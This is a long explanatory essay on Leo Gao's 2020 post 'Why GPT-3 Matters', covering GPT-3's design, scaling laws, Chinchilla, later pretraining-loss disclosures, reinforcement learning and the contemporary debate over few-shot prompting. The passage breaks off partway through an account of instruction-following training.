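# Leo Gao's "Why GPT-3 Matters" and the early argument for scaling language models

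## The post, its argument and the model it describes

*Why GPT-3 Matters* (2020) is a blog post by Leo Gao about GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI presented in May 2020. OpenAI described the model in Brown, Mann and colleagues' *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), a 72-page paper that Gao set out to summarise. He ended by arguing that GPT-3 mattered even though it did worse than the best specialised systems on most tests. His reasons were that making language models bigger was still making them better, and that a single model could now do many tasks nobody had trained it to do. He concluded that human-level generalisation in language was a matter of time.

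Gao published the first version on his personal blog on 29 May 2020 as "GPT-3: A Brief Summary". He later revised it and changed the title to "Why GPT-3 Matters". It had the new title by 21 July, when Downes (2020), who writes about online education, recommended it to his readers. The revised text describes applications that people had built through OpenAI's API, the service that lets outside programmers send text to the model, so Gao could draw on some weeks of other people's experience. The claim that performance still scaled smoothly was already in the first version.

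Gao was almost unknown in 2020. The bibliographic entry *Leo Gao* on CSAuthors lists no papers from before that year. He was a blogger who ran his own experiments on language models, and five weeks after the post he helped start the volunteer group EleutherAI, according to its *FAQ*. In *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen remarks on how little interest researchers took in GPT-3 when it came out.

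### How a language model works

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-3 uses the same vocabulary as its predecessor GPT-2, about 50,000 tokens, and at each point in a text it gives every one of them a probability of coming next. An earlier essay of Gao's, *The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models* (2019), has the formula:

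p(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. To generate text, the model picks a token according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. "Autoregressive" in the essay's title refers to this loop.

The predictions depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. The loss is the average error over these predictions. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of one quarter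 gives a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a confident correct prediction gives a loss near zero.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Brown and colleagues measured a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3 on the Penn Tree Bank, a collection of text older than the modern internet. The previous best for a model not specially trained on that collection was 35.8. In terms of loss, this is a drop from about 3.58 to 3.02.

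A pretrained language model only continues text. Until GPT-3, the usual way to make one do a particular task was fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters by training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead put the task into the input. For translation into French, the input might contain a dozen English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then one more English sentence left untranslated. The most likely continuation is the missing translation. This is called few-shot prompting, and it leaves the parameters unchanged. With one example it is called one-shot prompting, and with only an instruction in plain language, zero-shot prompting. GPT-3 can take in 2,048 tokens at a time, enough for roughly 10 to 100 examples. Prompting also avoids the computation that fine-tuning needs to update the model,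 as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out.

### A very large GPT-2

Gao's description of the model starts with a table of the largest autoregressive models of the preceding years. All of them are Transformers, a type of neural network that passes text through a stack of layers. The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token in these layers. The last column here comes from the rule of thumb explained below, not from Gao's table.

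| Model | Parameters (billions) | Layers | Width | Context (tokens) | 12 × layers × width² (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.110 | 12 | 768 | 512 | 0.085 |
| GPT-2 | 1.542 | 48 | 1,600 | 1,024 | 1.47 |
| Megatron-LM | 8.3 | 72 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 8.2 |
| Turing-NLG | 17 | 78 | 4,256 | 1,024 | 17.0 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 96 | 12,288 | 2,048 | 173.9 |

GPT-3 has ten times the parameters of Turing-NLG, the Microsoft model that had been the largest, yet it is only a little deeper. Gao explains that the parameter count grows with the square of the width. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study from four months earlier, gives the rule behind this. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of four square grids of parameters, width by width,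 and the feed-forward part consists of two grids that are four times as long on one side. Each layer therefore has 4 + 8 = 12 times the width squared in parameters.

For GPT-3, the calculation is 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 173.9 billion parameters. For Turing-NLG, it is 12 × 78 × 4,256², or 17.0 billion. GPT-3's extra layers multiply the count by 1.23. Its layers are also 2.89 times as wide, which multiplies the count by 2.89², or 8.3, so width explains most of the growth. The table that turns tokens into lists of numbers adds 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-3, bringing the total close to the official 175 billion.

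Gao guessed that GPT-3 is so wide because wide layers are easier to split across many processors, and Brown and colleagues say they chose the shape for efficiency on their hardware. He added that in his own experiments wide models had a sizeable advantage over deep ones for the same compute (the total arithmetic used in training). That claim looks doubtful, because when Kaplan and colleagues varied the shape while keeping the number of parameters fixed, the loss changed by only a few percent.

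Gao calls GPT-3 "essentially just a downright massive version of GPT-2". The other design changes are small. GPT-3 has twice the context and uses a sparser form of attention in every other layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) made the same point in the same week, but as a complaint, in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. The lack of novelty helps Gao's argument, because if little besides size changed, size probably explains the improvement. But the training data changed too. OpenAI's paper has a cleaner comparison, in which Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each.

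Filtered web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of GPT-3's training text. The rest came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. OpenAI gave extra weight to the sources it trusted more, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl pages.

Some of Gao's figures need correcting. He put the memory needed to load the model at 300GB, but 175 billion parameters at two bytes each take 350GB. He gave the data as 500 billion tokens, or 700GB. The token count is right (the parts add up to 499 billion), and a footnote explains that the 700GB is his own extrapolation. Brown and colleagues give a size only for Common Crawl, 570GB, and scaling that up in proportion gives about 694GB, so his estimate is fair. However, it describes the whole dataset, and the training run of 300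 billion tokens did not get through all of it. None of this damages his argument. His statement that performance improved across four orders of magnitude of model size comes closer to doing so, since the range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters is a factor of 1,400, or about three orders of magnitude.

### What Gao had expected

Half a year earlier, Gao had been much less sure that making models larger would help. In *The Difficulties of Text Generation*, he granted that GPT-2 wrote far better than anything before it but described flaws that bigger models might not fix.

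One was repetition. Ari Holtzman and colleagues had found in 2019 that searching for GPT-2's most probable continuation produced its worst text, bland and full of loops, and they blamed the search for high probability. Gao blamed the training. He argued that an ideal model of English would give loops a low probability, so its most probable text would be good English. This reasoning is shaky, because even a perfect model's most probable text can be nothing like a normal one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable run of a hundred tosses is a hundred heads, but that run will almost certainly never occur.

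Gao was more worried about another flaw, exposure bias. In training, the model predicts from text that people wrote, but when it generates text, it predicts from its own output, so early mistakes feed into later predictions and the errors compound. Gao admitted that the evidence for a sharp drop in quality after a certain length was anecdotal. He expected the remedy to come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good output as a whole, and suggested using it to tune existing pretrained models as an intermediate step. Developers now train their leading models this way.

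At the end of 2019, Leo Gao published a survey, *The Decade of Deep Learning*, in which he listed as a weakness of neural networks that they "cannot generalize beyond individual tasks". Five months later he was writing about GPT-3, which wrote code, answered medical questions and produced poetry on request.

Gao writes in the first footnote of *Why GPT-3 Matters* that he had thought the race for larger models would soon come to "a temporary standstill" while researchers worked on better ways of generating text, perhaps with reinforcement learning. He "most certainly had not expected" such a massive model so soon, and he dropped everything to write about it. So he was not a long-standing believer in scale who saw GPT-3 as confirmation. But his forecast was about what laboratories would choose to build, and the post does not return to the separate question of whether size alone cures repetition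 or exposure bias.

### The closing argument

The argument takes up the last two paragraphs of the post. Set out as steps, it goes like this:

1. Performance still rises smoothly with size. Gao saw no point of diminishing returns; the trend had continued for at least another order of magnitude "with no signs of stopping".
2. One model does tasks that it was never trained for, including some that its developers had not anticipated.
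3. So it is possible for a model someday to reach human levels of generalisation in language.
4. What is possible becomes practical in time.

OpenAI's paper reports that language models improve smoothly as they grow and that GPT-3 can do tasks it was never trained for. Gao took both findings from it, and anyone can check them. Brown and colleagues were more careful than Gao about the second. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples in its input or recognises one from its training text. If it mostly recognises tasks, "never trained for" is too strong.

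The argument is weakest in its step to human-level generalisation. A curve that is still improving at 175 billion parameters is a good reason to expect a better model at ten times that size. But it doesn't show how much further the curve must go before a model generalises as people do, or whether it will flatten first. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening in their own data, but still wrote that it must come eventually. The argument also depends on better prediction continuing to produce broader ability, which Gao does not argue for separately. However, he claims only that human level is possible "someday", which is much weaker than a forecast.

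Gao offers no support for the maxim that the possible becomes practical. It often holds for computing, but sending people to the Moon became possible in 1969 and is still out of almost everyone's reach. The difference is largely cost, and Gao doesn't say how much GPT-3 cost to train. An estimate was available in Li's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, which put training at 355 years on a single graphics processor and $4.6 million at the cheapest cloud prices, or about $1.50 an hour. That calculation comes from a company that rents out computing power, and it leaves out salaries, failed runs and the smaller models. Even so, the figure would have helped Gao's case, because many companies could afford $4.6 million, and even a model ten times the size would not have been absurdly expensive.

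He also gives no date. "Only a matter of time" could mean five years or fifty, so no later model could have disproved that claim taken alone.

The post also does not discuss alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. The harms Gao discusses come from people misusing a tool, or from a tool picking up prejudice from its training text. He found it somewhat alarming that people could not tell GPT-3's news stories from real ones, and he went through OpenAI's findings on misinformation and on bias by gender, race and religion. He objected that OpenAI had not done the statistics to show that larger models are less biased. He does not consider what a system with human-level generalisation might do without anyone misusing it.

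## Do larger models keep getting better?

Gao conflated three claims when he wrote that he saw no point of diminishing returns. The first is that the loss has not hit a plateau, and he was right about that. The second, stronger claim is that each extra unit of compute brings as much improvement as the last, which the formula in OpenAI's own paper rules out. He implied the third, that parameter count drives the gains, by attributing the gains to GPT-3's massive size. Two years later, a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that he and most of the field had put too much weight on parameters.

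### A smooth curve with shrinking returns

The idea that the loss falls predictably comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who trained language models of many sizes and fitted formulas to the results. Their scaling laws of January 2020 are:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / parameters)^0.076

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / tokens of training text)^0.095

loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / compute)^0.050

The unit of compute here is the petaflop/s-day, which is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Each formula applies when nothing else limits the model, so the formula for parameters assumes plenty of training text.

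All three are power laws, which means that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, whether the model grows from one million to two million or from 100 billion to 200 billion. On a chart whose axes both rise in multiples of ten, a power law is a straight line, which makes it easy to imagine the trend continuing forever.

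Brown and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to the GPT-3 family:

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, for which the formula predicts a loss of 1.73. The measured losses stayed close to the predicted curve for two orders of magnitude of compute beyond the range Kaplan and colleagues had covered. Gao therefore had good evidence that no plateau had arrived.

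The exponent, 0.048, is very small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.048, or 0.895, so the loss falls by about 10%. If the formula went on holding beyond GPT-3, it would give these values:

| Compute, as a multiple of GPT-3's | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | |
| 10 | 1.55 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 0.15 |

Going from the first row to the second takes additional compute equal to nine GPT-3 training runs and lowers the loss by 0.18. The next step takes another ninety runs' worth and lowers it by 0.16, so each unit of compute lowers the loss about one eleventh as much. Halving the loss would take 2^(1/0.048) times the compute, or roughly 1.9 million times. At Li's estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, that would cost more than $8 trillion.

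So returns were diminishing even though the curve was smooth. Gao may have meant only that GPT-3 had not fallen below the trend line, which is correct.

### Chinchilla and the missing data

OpenAI trained GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions on the same amount of text, so compute increased only because model size did. The results could not show whether the same compute would have produced a better model if OpenAI had trained a smaller one for longer, a limitation that was easy to miss in 2020.

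That option was neglected because Kaplan and colleagues had advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Other laboratories followed this advice, and for the next two years they trained ever larger models on roughly the amount of text used for GPT-3.

In March 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reported a direct test. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The compute for a training run is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text. The team estimated the best choice in three ways:

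- It trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and looked up, for each amount of compute, which run had the lowest loss.
- It fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. The loss traced a valley, higher for models that were too small or too large, and the bottom of the valley marked the best size.
- It fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs.

All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, so ten times the compute should go to a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

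Hoffmann and colleagues traced the earlier mistake partly to the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each training step. Developers gradually lower it during a run so that the parameters can settle. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, regardless of training length, and a model stopped partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point. Their short runs therefore had higher losses than they could have had, which distorted the trade-off between model size and data. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

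DeepMind then ran a test at full scale. It already had Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same amount of compute, it trained Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, GPT-3, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

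The fitted formula shows why. It has the form

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The next term is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the last is the penalty for limited training. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With those values, the penalties for four models work out as follows:

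| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Penalty for limited size | Penalty for limited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

By these numbers, making GPT-3 infinitely large but training it on the same text would have lowered its loss by only 0.06, while training the original model on unlimited text could have lowered it by 0.25. These estimates are rough because the formula extrapolates from much smaller models and estimates a smaller optimal model size than the other two methods do. But the difference is too large to be explained by errors in the fit.

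Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb. By that rule, OpenAI would have done better to spend GPT-3's compute on training a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. So Gao saw a real trend but credited it to the wrong quantity. Larger models were improving even though they were trained on far too little text.

Parameter counts have since become an even poorer guide. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that budget leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users may train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run.

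The scaling laws of 2020 had no term like E, so taken literally they let the loss fall towards zero. In this formula, E sets a floor, so the curve has to flatten at some point, though how far away that point is remains an open question.

### GPT-4.5 and the flat years

In 2025 many people thought the gains from scaling had leveled off. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February of that year to a lukewarm reception. The model was very large, slow and expensive to run, and most of its advantage was supposed to come from more pretraining.

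GPT-4.5's scores are better than that reception suggests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-3.5 scores 119, the original GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-4.5 scores 137. The margins of error are wide, but the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 looks at least as big as the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Competition from OpenAI's own models hurt GPT-4.5. Two months before its release, OpenAI had released o1, which gets its strength from reinforcement learning and scores 142. GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model released in April 2025, scores the same as GPT-4.5.

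Two explanations fit these numbers without assuming a plateau. One is that pretraining still worked, but reinforcement learning, being new, gave more improvement for the same money. The other is that OpenAI probably could not give GPT-4.5 the reinforcement learning that had made o1 strong, because a model has to generate enormous numbers of trial answers during that training, and the machines of early 2025 were badly suited to running a model of that size.

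Outsiders could not check whether pretraining itself had stalled until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's loss figures. He released them because he wants AI developers to agree on common limits, based partly on the loss, for how far to push their models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the other techniques of modern AI as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Gao was betting on something close to this in 2020.

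overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40% and the later model about 47%.

The loss did not fall steadily. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Across 13 models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except for the larger GPT-4.5. The big improvements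 began with GPT-5.3.

The plateau that people described in 2025 was therefore real, at least at OpenAI, but they were wrong to think it was permanent. Raschka (2026) had argued throughout that pretraining had merely become boring, and in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* took the figures as confirmation.

OpenAI's loss figures test Gao's claim only indirectly. The series leaves out GPT-3 and starts with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures the loss on text held back from its own codebase, and program code is much more predictable than ordinary prose, so the loss of 0.99 here can't be compared with the 1.73 from GPT-3's formula. The chart also plots the loss against the date. Raschka would have preferred training compute, and without that nobody outside OpenAI can work out whether the returns on compute got better or worse. A newer model may be larger, trained on more or better text, or trained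 with a more efficient method, and the chart shows only the combined effect.

Mowshowitz also says the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's software splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The loss is an average per token, so such a change could shift it even if the predictions were no better or worse. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, though he grants that the held-out text is small.

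If the acceleration is real, it may have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute within a few months. This is consistent with a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, average progress over the slow and fast years was less dramatic than the recent jump, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate the recent rate far into the future.

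No one knows how low perplexity can go. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among the weaknesses that Pachocki himself concedes. The figures show that pretraining was still improving in late 2026, six years after Gao's post, but they don't show how much further it can improve.

### What reinforcement learning added

Jared Kaplan, the scaling laws paper's first author and now chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied to Pachocki on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Kaplan called the loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining,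 but he objected that it does not reflect anything that happens later.

His examples come from OpenAI's models. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary in Japanese, has the losses themselves:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
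|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Comparing GPT-4o with o1 is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in the public record. Their losses are so similar that o1 was probably built on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o or a close relative. If so, nearly all of the 15.5-point gap between their scores comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show the same pattern less strongly. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

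The extra training works by trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed ones less so. Over many problems, the model learns to write out a long line of reasoning before it answers, to check its steps and to abandon an approach that isn't working. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which Gao had hoped in 2019 would serve a different purpose, making text more coherent.

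None of this necessarily makes the model better at predicting what other people wrote, and overfeed.news reports that OpenAI said such reasoning does not lower the loss. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets it access that knowledge.

The effect shows up in the overall pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning models appeared at about the same time. The timing alone doesn't show that they caused the speed-up, but *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) strengthens the case by looking at each company separately. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's made a similar jump only in late 2025. Many people credit Anthropic's jump to AI agents helping with the research, but nostalgebraist suggests that each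 company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning. Pretraining alone would not easily explain two separate jumps.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress comes from outside pretraining. He studied reasoning models whose parameters are public. Among those with equally good pretraining losses, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. About half of the progress in these models therefore happened without them getting better at predicting text. The result was much the same whether he measured the loss on code or on web pages. He is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

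Loss also seems to have improved without a matching gain in ability. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026, but the general capability indices show no comparable jump, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use a long output, so a model with better predictions may not yet take full advantage of them when it has room to reason at length.

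Reinforcement learning still depends on pretraining, because it can only reward good attempts that the model already makes sometimes, and a better pretrained model makes more of them. Researchers disagree about how much further it could go without better pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Raschka expects the large labs to keep investing in pretraining, and thinks some of the gains will come from dull work such as deciding how much code to include in the training text.

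## From better prediction to general ability

A falling loss shows that a model is getting better at predicting the next token. Gao's conclusion was about general ability, and he based it on GPT-3's benchmark results and on demonstrations people had built with OpenAI's API. Some of his examples are weaker than he thought, and he left out a few stronger ones.

### What GPT-3 could do

Gao was right that GPT-3 did worse than the best fine-tuned systems on most benchmarks and better on a few. *Why GPT-3 Matters* lists Penn Tree Bank, LAMBADA and PhysicalQA as wins over fine-tuned systems, but all three wins need qualification.

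The Penn Tree Bank record that GPT-3 broke belonged to GPT-2, and nobody had tuned GPT-2 for that collection either.

LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a paragraph. GPT-3 got 86.4% right with examples in its prompt, against a previous best of 68.0%. LAMBADA has no labelled training set, so there was no ordinary fine-tuned record to beat. GPT-3's result is still good evidence for Gao, because other researchers had recently used this benchmark to argue against scaling. Doubling the size of the model had brought only 1.5 points, and they concluded that ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3, with ten times the parameters of the previous record holder, gained 8 points without examples and 18 with them. The examples helped because a paragraph can continue in many ways, and nothing else in the prompt shows that the answer must be exactly one word.

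PhysicalQA tests common sense about everyday objects. GPT-3 scored 82.8%, compared with 79.4% for the best fine-tuned system. But Brown and colleagues found that 29% of the questions might overlap with GPT-3's training text, and the model scored about three points lower on the rest. They suspected that the overlapping questions were easier, since a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. They could not prove this, so they marked the result with an asterisk. Subtracting three points would put GPT-3 roughly level with the fine-tuned system.

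TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, would have supported Gao's argument better. GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the questions correctly from memory, while a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents got 68.0% right.

Gao lists SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, among the losses. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task, far below the record of 89.0 but slightly above the 69.0 that BERT-Large, an older model, reached after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples. He also counts the Winograd test of ambiguous pronouns as a significant loss, although GPT-3 was only 1.5 points behind. It did far worse on DROP, which combines reading with simple calculation, scoring 36.5 against 89.1.

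Gao's claim that GPT-3 can "finally do some arithmetic" is about right. With 50 worked examples, it added two-digit numbers perfectly and got 80% of three-digit sums right, but only about 25% of four-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17, so the model had not memorised a table of answers. Its mistakes included failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was working through the calculation.

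About 80 Americans per model read short news articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. A second test with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%. These results show that GPT-3 wrote fluent prose. They are weaker evidence of general ability, since the model had no access to the facts behind the headlines and the readers judged only who wrote each article.

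### One model, "asked nicely"

Gao was more impressed by the range of tasks GPT-3 could do than by any single score. The same model wrote code, turned plain English into computer commands, summarised passages for seven-year-olds and imitated famous people. For each task, users only "asked nicely", as Gao puts it, by writing a different prompt, and the model's parameters stayed the same. He estimated that what took about 15 minutes of prompt writing with GPT-3 would have taken days or weeks of collecting data and fine-tuning with GPT-2.

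That is a difference in kind, and the benchmarks do not measure it. However, people share demonstrations that work. These successes can show that a model is versatile, but not how often it fails, and Gao gives no failure rates for these applications.

### The case against

nostalgebraist (2020) made the most detailed objection of the time, partly in the post that called OpenAI's paper disappointing and partly in the long argument below it on the forum LessWrong. He was no sceptic about language models. He had fine-tuned GPT-2 on at least 11 collections of text and ran a bot that published 15 or more posts a day. He thought GPT-2 had already shown a broad grasp of language, and he did not see what few-shot prompting added.

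Gao questioned whether the examples in a prompt teach the model anything. OpenAI had given GPT-3 fifty solved sums before each arithmetic question, and he asked what the fiftieth could convey that the forty-ninth had not. If the model had learned arithmetic from its training text, the examples only helped it select which skill to use. If it was working out the rules from the examples, it had a general ability to reason about unfamiliar systems, which he thought unlikely. He suggested testing this by inventing a false arithmetic, in which the plus sign means something else, and seeing whether the model can learn it from examples.

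The scores in OpenAI's paper suggest that he was right about arithmetic but not about every task. GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit additions right with no examples, 99.6% with one and 100% with fifty. A single example produced nearly all the improvement, as one would expect if it merely identified the task. In another test, the model had to recover a word from a string with a random punctuation mark or space between each letter and the next. It scored 8% with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Such strings are rare in ordinary text, so GPT-3 probably did learn something from the examples.

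He also argued that increasing model size was bringing smaller gains on many tasks. Although the loss fell smoothly, he read the charts as showing that few-shot scores on reading comprehension, PhysicalQA and several SuperGLUE tasks had nearly levelled off by 175 billion parameters, well below the scores of fine-tuned systems. On other tasks the scores fluctuated too much to show a trend.

A commenter called dxu answered that a flat line might only mean that the model was still too small. On eight tasks, dxu pointed out, scores had stayed flat or noisy over a range of sizes and then climbed quickly, and the tasks that looked stuck in 2020 might do the same later. nostalgebraist looked at the charts again and replied that most of these jumps were indistinguishable from noise. The two of them left it there, but the paper's appendix has the numbers. These are few-shot scores, in percent:

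| Task | 2.7 billion parameters | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion | Description in the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD (reading) | 86.6 | 87.9 | 88.9 | 89.0 | flat |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 55.6 | 55.2 | 60.8 | 65.4 | flat |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 70.3 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 77.5 | jump or noise |
| CB (whether a statement follows) | 67.9 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 82.1 | jump or noise |
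| Three-digit addition | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 80.4 | jump |

CB supports the objection that the scores are noisy. It has only 56 questions, so its 16-point gain comes from nine more correct answers. BoolQ has more than 3,000 questions, and its gain is too large to be chance. That gain may not be a sudden jump, though, because the last step in the table is a thirteenfold increase in model size, while the earlier steps are only about twofold. BoolQ rose 8.2 points between 760 million and 13 billion parameters, a factor of 17, so the final 7.3-point gain roughly continues that pace. OpenBookQA was still rising and should not have been on the list of flat tasks. Three-digit addition, tested on 2,000 problems, shows a sudden jump even after allowing for noise and the larger last step.

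So dxu was right that abilities can appear abruptly, although several of the eight examples were poor. The prediction about stuck tasks also held for later models in at least one important case. In the Words in Context test, the task is to determine whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, and Brown and colleagues thought its left-to-right design might be to blame. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that a later model with 540 billion parameters scored well above chance without the design change they had suggested. Even before that, someone in the LessWrong thread reported that a user had halved the gap on this test by writing a better prompt for GPT-3, so the flat line was partly due to OpenAI's prompts.

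About a year and a half after the original post, nostalgebraist reviewed it and stood by most of it. He still thought that describing few-shot prompting as a kind of learning had caused a lot of confusion, and that OpenAI had devoted too much of the paper to matching BERT's results when GPT-3 could probably do new things. He withdrew his complaint about the name GPT-3 and his remark that this was about the least interesting Transformer paper imaginable, which he now called "just wrong, even as hyperbole". He also admitted that he had treated as settled the disputed claim that large models are basically like small ones. He still believed it, and made the wider case in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021).

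Gao admitted that the API had "blindsided" him. He had thought few-shot prompting was a scientific demonstration and had not realized that OpenAI meant people to use the model that way.

### Prompting won, after more training

In the 2020 thread, nostalgebraist predicted that people would always prefer fine-tuning as a practical tool. In his experience, spending a few days preparing data for the exact problem gave better results than anything he could get without it. Prompting instead became the normal way to use language models, though the models people have prompted since GPT-3 have had a good deal of extra training.

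Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI did this. The problem was that GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token on a web page, which is a different aim from doing what a user wants. Given an instruction, it might make something up or ignore part of the request. The team hired 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

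- Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
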